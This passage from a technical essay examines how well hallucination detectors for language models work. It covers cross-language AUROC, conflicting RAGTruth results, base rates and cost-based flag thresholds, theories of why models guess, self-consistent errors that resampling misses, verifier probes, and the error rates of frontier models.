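|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | – | – |
| German | 64% | 13 points | 0.04 |
| Hindi | 32% | 45 points | 0.09 |
| Bengali | 28% | 49 points | 0.08 |
| Urdu | 26% | 51 points | 0.07 |

The detector's AUROC changed much less than the models' accuracy. Some of the fall in accuracy probably comes from labelling errors, because the study counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer, and names can have several spellings in these languages.

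Even when a detector's AUROC is stable across languages, its unflagged answers can be wrong much more often in one language than in another. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers in both English and Bengali. At the error rates in the table, 7% of the unflagged English answers would be wrong, compared with 39% of the unflagged Bengali ones.

A detector trained on English may also fail in other languages. The study trained classifiers on the models' internal states and tested them on the Urdu questions about capitals. Training on Urdu answers gave an average AUROC of 0.70, training on all five languages gave 0.67, and training on English alone gave about 0.52, which is close to guessing. Although these classifiers used internal states rather than text alone, the result is a good reason to train and test a detector on every language it will be used for.

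### Two results for one dataset

RAGTruth contains questions and other tasks that a model must complete from supplied documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call it an unsolved benchmark and report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their results table also contains scores of 0.39 and 0.78. Li and colleagues report scores of up to 0.84.

The two studies scored different answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had Llama 3.3 70B read 500 expert-labelled answers that came with RAGTruth. RAGTruth is older than Llama 3.3, so other models must have written those answers. Llama's internal states and further samples could reflect its own uncertainty, but not that of the model that made the mistake. Li and colleagues had each model write new answers to the RAGTruth prompts, so the detectors examined the model responsible for the errors.

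SAPLMA, which classifies a model's internal states, allows the fairest comparison because both studies trained it on labelled answers. It scored 0.46 on the stored answers and between 0.70 and 0.78 on the new ones. Another method, MIND, scored 0.84 when Li and colleagues trained it on correct labels, and 0.51 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their version on labels guessed from entropy.

The labels may also account for some of the gap. GPT-4o mini labelled the new answers and may have missed small unsupported details that the human experts would have marked. If so, the errors it did label would be larger and easier to detect. Neither study scored its detectors with the other's labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

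The gap is smaller for text-only detectors. The best score in OpenHalDet was 0.71, for SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.54 in the other study. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report in their reproducibility notes that they generated all text at temperature 0. If that includes the ten samples for SelfCheckGPT, the samples would have been practically identical, so comparing them could not have revealed any disagreement.

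RAGTruth measures faithfulness to documents, so neither result is direct evidence about factual errors. Their conflict is still a strong reason to test a detector on answers from the generator it will check, especially if the detector relies on resampling.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Precision falls sharply as errors become rarer. If a detector catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct items, 73% of its flags are right when 40% of the items are false, but only 4% when 1% of the items are false.

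Test sets often have base rates near the higher figure, but reference lists written or checked by people are usually closer to the lower one. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, used a GPTZero tool to screen its 2026 submissions for invented references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report that the tool scanned more than 700,000 citations and flagged about 9,000 (1.3%), in around 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check.

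GPTZero's tool searches the web and scholarly databases, so it has far more evidence than a reference-free detector. ICLR (2026) still reported a "significant false positive rate" and gave the example of a paper with a non-English title that the authors had translated into English. Area chairs reviewed the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references and gave authors a way to appeal. The chairs declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many papers they had rejected.

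"False positive rate" here presumably means the share of flags that were wrong. For detectors, the term means the share of real citations that the tool flagged. That rate cannot have been much above 1.3%, even if every flag was a mistake. Text-only detectors rarely get close to a rate that low without missing most errors.

Suppose 1% of those 700,000 citations had been false. The detector with 80% recall and 20% false alarms would have flagged about 144,000 citations, 139,000 of them wrongly. At one minute per check, reviewing 144,000 flags would take 2,400 hours, compared with 150 hours for 9,000 flags.

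Published papers can have a much lower base rate. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes an audit of biomedical papers from 2023 to early 2026. The audit counted 4,046 of 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000, as fabricated because their titles did not appear in any of four databases. At that rate, about one in every 6,000 of our detector's flags would be correct. Ali and Elawady altered 20% of the citations in their pilot study, and at that base rate half of our detector's flags would be correct.

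It also matters whether the unit being checked is a citation or a whole paper. If 1% of citations were false and the errors were spread at random, a third of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. In practice, false citations seem to cluster, as the ICLR figures average about nine flags per affected manuscript. Once someone has confirmed one invented reference in a list, all the others are worth checking.

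When reviewers have time for only a fixed number of checks, they can sort the items by score and start at the top. *Nature*'s news team used a tool from the company Grounded AI to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and reporters checked the top 100. According to Naddaf and Quill, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 13 remained unclear, and 22 had only genuine references, so at least a fifth of these top-ranked flags were wrong. The tool also found some risk in a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, so the number of bad references it missed is unknown.

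### Choosing a threshold from the costs

If a flag leads to a lookup, two costs determine the best threshold. Let L be the cost of looking up one item and M the cost of letting one error through, measured in the same unit. If an item has probability p of being false, leaving it unchecked costs p · M on average. A lookup is therefore worthwhile when

p > L / M.

If a lookup takes one minute and a missed error causes 100 minutes of later work, checking saves time on average for any item with more than a 1% chance of being false. This assumes that a lookup always reveals an error if there is one. If it reveals only a share s of the errors, the threshold rises to L / (s · M), where L is the lookup time and M is the later work caused by a missed error.

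The rule needs scores that work as probabilities at the base rate in use, and many detectors do not provide them. The alternative is to measure recall r and false-positive rate f at several thresholds on the answers set aside for this purpose, and then choose the threshold with the lowest cost per item. With base rate b,

cost = L · [r·b + f·(1 − b)] + M · b·(1 − r).

The first part is the time spent on lookups, and the second is the time lost to errors the detector misses. The next table gives the total in minutes per 1,000 claims, with L = 1 and M = 100. The three thresholds are for a hypothetical detector with an AUROC of at least 0.86, which is better than most text-only results in OpenHalDet.

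| What gets checked | 40% false | 1% false | 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Flags at a high threshold (r = 50%, f = 5%) | 20,230 | 555 | 100 |
| Flags at a middle threshold (r = 80%, f = 20%) | 8,440 | 406 | 221 |
| Flags at a low threshold (r = 95%, f = 50%) | 2,680 | 555 | 505 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When 40% of the claims are false, looking up every claim has the lowest cost, so the detector doesn't help, even though 73% of its flags at the middle threshold are correct. When 1% are false, using the middle threshold cuts the cost by more than half, even though only 4% of its flags are correct. Precision alone is therefore a poor way to judge whether a detector is worth using. When only 0.1% are false, checking nothing costs as little as any other choice.

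The middle threshold is best at 1%. Moving down to it from the high threshold adds about 150 lookups and catches three more errors, or 50 lookups per error. Moving down again adds about 300 lookups and catches only 1.5 more errors, or 200 lookups per error. Since a missed error is as bad as 100 lookups, only the first move is worthwhile.

A different calculation applies if a flag leads directly to a penalty, such as rejecting a paper, with no lookup in between. Let W be the cost of penalising someone wrongly. Acting on the flag is then worthwhile only when

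p > W / (W + M).

If a wrongful rejection is nine times as bad as a missed error, rejecting a flagged output is justified only when the probability that it contains an error exceeds 90%. A detector that is right in 4% of its flags falls far short of that, so a person should confirm the error before anyone acts on a flag.

The base rate of errors and the harm done by missed errors and false alarms will change over time. A new version of the generator may make fewer errors, or users may start asking about a subject it handles badly. Someone has to keep labelling a small random sample that includes unflagged answers to notice these changes. People who check only flagged answers can measure how many alarms are false, but not how many errors the detector misses.

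## Why errors stated with confidence get through

Most of the detectors described so far miss a wrong date if the generator states it plainly and repeats it whenever someone asks again. This is partly because of a limit that applies to every detector.

### The lowest error rate a detector can reach

Let p be the probability that an answer is false, given everything the detector can see and everything it already knows. The best it can do is to call the answer false when p is above one half and true otherwise. It will then be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so over many answers

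lowest possible error rate = average of min(p, 1 − p).

Suppose that 30% of the dates in a generator's answers are wrong, that the wrong dates look just like the right ones, and that the detector judges only by form. Then each date has a 30% chance of being wrong given its form, and the detector's lowest possible error rate is 30%, which it can reach by accepting every date. Its AUROC cannot rise above 0.5, because there is no basis in the text for ranking one date above another.

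A detector's knowledge changes p. If the detector knows 80% of the dates, p is 0 or 1 for those and stays at 0.3 for the rest, so the lowest possible error rate falls to 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. A better training method or prompt can bring a detector closer to that rate, but only new information can lower it. The labelled examples in the theorem of Karbasi and colleagues also make detection possible by supplying information, since each label gives the detector a fact.

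Real text contains some hints of error, but they may not help much. In Sadi and colleagues' test of five open models, the published rates imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones about 40% of the time. Checking for hedges therefore lowers the best possible error rate in judging answers right or wrong only from 44% to 40%.

More samples from the generator also add information, but they can mislead. If every sample gives the same wrong date, 1912, the agreement makes that date look more likely to be true, so p goes down when it should go up.

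### Why models guess at facts they never learned

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links the difficulty of recognising false statements to the reason models produce them. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with an added experiment on four frontier models.

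Their theory concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and the other half are false statements picked at random. A classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as this classifier. If there are |E| possible false texts, the classifier accepts a text as valid when the model's probability of writing it is above 1/|E|. With |V| possible valid texts, the theorem is

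generation error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

In a simplified example, the model never saw one person's birthday, and the only possible texts are the 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. The right date makes up half of the test, so rejecting it gives a misclassification rate of 1/2. By the theorem, the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

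The factor of 2 arises because half the texts in the test are true and half are false. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false texts. That is more than twice the text's share of the test, which is 1/(2|E|). If the classifier rejects true texts, the model gives them too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability goes to false texts.

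A model that isn't calibrated can avoid the errors that the bound implies for a calibrated one. If it answers "I don't know" about every birthday while the training text usually states the date, δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. For this reason, OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect when facts follow no pattern. They count *singletons*, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Let sr be the number of singletons divided by the number N of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

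error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated model gets at least about 18% wrong. The bound is nearly tight, since there is also a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above sr. Facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, have a singleton rate of zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

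The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not yet include prompts or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind that result, one of which is that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a person's first language is much easier to guess if you know their country of birth. One version of the earlier bound also gives no information once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Innovation* derives further lower bounds to complement the earlier one.

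Citations don't fit the singleton account well either. Most published works appear in several places, such as a journal's site, the author's web page and other papers' reference lists, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

The consequence most useful for detection is that a model's guesses about unseen facts should vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A resampling detector would have flagged any of these answers because they disagree. The singleton theorem therefore explains errors that resampling can catch, but not errors that the model repeats.

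### Why a guess is worded like a fact

After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that some survive because the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer containing factual errors.

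The incentive changes if a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q − L · (1 − q) on average, so guessing pays only when

q > L / (1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a 1-point penalty for errors makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a 9-point penalty makes it worthwhile above 90%.

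On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini looks better by accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the questions. When GPT-5-mini was told in the prompt that only correct answers counted, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its errors rose to 76.7%. One extra instruction can therefore give a detector almost four times as many errors to find in the same model's answers.

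This argument is about why models answer when they are unsure, but it also applies to how they word their answers. A test that gives credit for "30 September" and none for "some time in autumn" rewards a specific guess. A model optimised for such tests would word its guesses like known facts, so a detector that looks for hedges would find none.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how incentives affect guessing by rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the claim that rewards influence guessing, but it does not show that benchmark scoring is the main reason commercial models guess.

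Models can make errors even when they know the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and also asked them about two facts, one that ruled out the wrong scientist and one that fitted the right one. In a setting called Claude-low, the model got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. For each model tested, at most 5.5% of errors came from not knowing either fact. The models chose between two given names, so the shares may be different for open questions.

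### The same wrong answer fifteen times

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that resampling misses. They had a model answer each question at temperature 0. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and *inconsistent* otherwise. They compared meanings by mutual entailment, as semantic entropy does.

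A different study has an example of such a stable error. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered baseball three times out of three, but the reference answer is football.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and SciQ questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

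They then built two test sets for each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of errors and an equal number of correct answers. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the answers by comparing them with references, and a manual check found only one wrong label in 300. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

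| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Generator's estimate that its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Trained probe on the generator's internal states | 0.925 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the untrained methods on inconsistent errors but slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent ones. Results were similar for the other combinations of model and question set, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

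The fall in semantic entropy's AUROC follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If all the answers agree, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, so no self-consistent error can score above a correct answer. Ties count half, so if a share k of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is k/2, or 0.46 when k is 92%. This formula is only approximate, because the score used 10 samples while the definition used 15, and some of the published AUROCs are a little above 0.5, the formula's maximum. The drops for the other three detectors are more informative, since the definition does not involve token probabilities, the generator's own verdict or its internal states.

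The temperature also affects which errors count as self-consistent. Samples agree more often at low temperatures, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues found at 0.5 would probably vary between samples at 1.

The cause of repeated errors is still unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. A calibrated model would spread its guesses, but Kalai and colleagues point out that later training can make a model less calibrated. A model that concentrates its probability on one guess will give that guess nearly every time.

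### How the mix of errors changes a detector's score

AUROC is an average over errors, so a detector's overall score depends on how many of the errors are self-consistent. If they make up a share s of the errors, semantic entropy on Llama's SciQ answers would score approximately

AUROC = s · 0.461 + (1 − s) · 0.882.

| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 |
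| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.55 |

This calculation assumes that correct answers in the two test sets score alike. It also suggests that a resampling detector can get worse as the generator improves. Suppose a small model makes 200 errors per 1,000 questions, 40 of them self-consistent, and a larger model makes 80 errors, including the same 40. The detector's AUROC would fall from 0.80 on the small model to 0.67 on the larger one.

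Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, provide figures that can test this formula. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, sampling three answers per question. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, generate one token at a time. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. A question counted as an error if none of the three answers contained the correct answer. They called the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the wrong answers agreed, and "Flickering" otherwise.

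For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77% of the errors were Ghosts. Disagreement between the samples had an AUROC of 0.51 on Ghosts and 0.96 on Flickering errors. The mixture formula gives 0.61 for all errors together, the same value Darshan and colleagues measured. The formula also matches their results for LLaDA on the other two question sets.

Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, disagreement scored between 0.34 and 0.55 on Ghosts and between 0.80 and 0.96 on Flickering errors. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is largely circular, because agreement is used both to define the groups and to compute the score. They therefore kept the groups fixed and measured how much the full responses differed in wording or in embeddings. Ghosts were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations, by 0.13 to 0.29 for wording and 0.08 to 0.26 for embeddings. These scores are only partly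 independent of the groups, since responses that give the same answer tend to resemble each other.

In a stricter test that did not compare samples, Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on the steps by which a diffusion model settles on a single answer. Ghosts were harder to detect in all six combinations, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. The classifier's AUROC on Ghosts was between 0.60 and 0.79, so there was some sign of these errors inside the model, but a detector with only the finished text could not have used it.

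Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of errors for Qwen, Llama and LLaDA, but 16% to 30% for Dream. These shares are not directly comparable with those in Tan and colleagues' study, because two matching answers out of three is a much weaker requirement than 16 out of 16.

### Reading the answer with a second model

Some detectors that use only text do better on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues had another language model, the verifier, read the question and the generator's answer, then trained a probe on the verifier's internal states to predict whether the answer was wrong. The verifier needs only the text, so this method also works when the generator's internal states are unavailable.

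The next table gives the AUROC for self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ. A probe on the generator itself scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Probe on the verifier alone | Combined with the generator's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

The text-only version with Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, far better than semantic entropy's 0.478 on the same errors. Adding the generator's internal states barely improved the score. Self-consistent errors can therefore be detected from the text. The large verifier may have learned the fact that the small generator got wrong, much as a strong judge model can correct a weaker one.

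The probe may also have learned something other than facts. A 3-billion-parameter verifier scored almost as well as the generator's own probe, although it presumably has less scientific knowledge than the 7-billion-parameter generator. The probe was trained on labelled SciQ answers, so it could have learned which kinds of question the generator tends to get wrong. A baseline given only the question would help distinguish these explanations, but Tan and colleagues did not include one.

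Their tests on unfamiliar material suggest how much the training data matters. When they trained the generator's own probe on TriviaQA instead of SciQ, its AUROC on these errors dropped from 0.825 to 0.749. Adding a 14-billion-parameter verifier raised the AUROC to 0.821. They did not publish the corresponding score for a verifier alone, so it is unclear how well the text-only version works on a new subject.

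*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports similar evidence from longer answers. It trained probes on five models to find invented entities, such as people or places. On text from a different model, a probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from its own model. According to the paper, this is evidence that the probes rely mostly on signs of factuality that are not specific to one model. The paper tested hallucinated entities in general, so it does not show how well the probes catch errors that a model repeats.

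The detectors in both studies work only after someone has labeled wrong answers. The verifier must also be an open model, because its internal states have to be accessible. If the generator is a leading commercial model, there may be no open model that knows the facts the generator gets wrong.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model helps only if it does not share the generator's mistake. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors and checked Llama 3.1 70B's answers to them. Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of these questions.

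Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more agreement. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choice.

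These results are compatible because the percentages refer to different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues left out every question that either model got right, while Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly. Suppose Llama got 75% of Qwen's questions right and gave the same wrong answer as Qwen on 60% of the others. The two models would then share an error on 15% of the questions. If Llama repeated two-thirds of those errors in every sample, the result would be 10%, close to the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found.

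The question format also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question may have one tempting wrong option that most models choose, so random choice is a low baseline for judging their agreement. An open question allows many more wrong answers, so two models are less likely to give the same one by chance.

More accurate models shared more errors, which is the more worrying result for a detector. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company added only about two percentage points. Using a judge from another company is therefore a limited precaution, particularly when both models are strong.

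Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct when it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted any wrong answer that both models gave.

Darshan and colleagues tested whether two models, LLaDA and Dream, made stable errors on the same questions. Both models answered the same 347 questions wrongly. LLaDA's errors were stable (Ghosts) on 248 of them and Dream's on 84, with 67 questions in both groups. That is only slightly more than the 60 or so expected if the two models' stability were unrelated, so a question that produces a stable error in one model may well produce varied answers in another. Darshan and colleagues did not check whether the two models repeated the same wrong answer. Like the other results on shared errors, this one comes from older or smaller models.

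### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also give a confident wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Simhi and colleagues began with questions that a model answered correctly every time, both at temperature 0 and in random samples. They then put extra text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test. If the model then answered wrongly, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and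 semantic entropy.

The researchers set the threshold for certainty at the point that best separated wrong answers from correct ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. *HACK*, a later study by an overlapping group, reports a range of 9% to 43%. These are shares of errors that the researchers induced by changing the prompt, so they do not measure how often confident errors occur in ordinary use.

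The certain errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a certain error under either prompt version had one under both, compared with less than 4% for random groups of errors of the same size. Models trained to follow instructions were more overconfident. About 20% of the induced errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the basic Mistral model, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Gemma 27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma 9B, or slightly more so.

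*HACK* also checked whether the models really had the knowledge by adjusting their internal activations to push them towards correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% on facts the models had seemed to know, and by less than 8% on the others. Different models also made different errors on facts that they all knew.

Combining knowledge with certainty gives four kinds of error, and a different check is likely to work for each.

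| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | Resample, or ask the bare question | Ask the bare question in a new conversation |
| The model does not know the fact | Resample | Use a model that knows the fact |

The suggestion in the upper right follows from how Simhi and colleagues chose their questions. The models answered all of them correctly when asked directly, so a detector that removed the story about the school project and asked again would have received a different answer. Repeating the whole prompt would often have produced the same error. SAC3 similarly rephrases the question before resampling. In ordinary conversations, however, it may be hard to tell which part of the context misled the model, and a detector cannot know beforehand which kind of error it faces.

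### How often frontier models answer wrongly

Frontier models still give many wrong answers on hard factual tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests recall in several professional fields and penalises wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on its leaderboard, 68%, and an overall score of 46. If that score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 10%, so when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score, 54, and an accuracy of at most 66%, so by the same calculation it answered at most about 12% of the questions wrongly.

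Developers' own figures can be much lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same day. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the models' performance. Hallucination rates depend on the questions, whether the denominator includes abstentions, and other details of the test, so these percentages are not reliable base rates for other applications.

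The experiment that Kalai and colleagues added in 2026 also gives an idea of how many errors by frontier models resampling can catch. In February, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four models that were recent at the time. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The percentages of wrong answers in the table are the score without a penalty minus the published score with a one-point penalty for errors.

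| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct after the check | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

This check caught about 68% of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only about a third of Claude's. It also rejected 8% to 27% of correct answers, depending on the model. More than two samples would probably have exposed more disagreement, so not every error that passed was one the model would repeat consistently.

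Claude declined to answer a third of the questions before the check. These may have included many where its guesses would have varied, which would make a larger share of its remaining errors stable across samples. Four models are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways. But if the explanation is right, training models to abstain when unsure will reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect by resampling.
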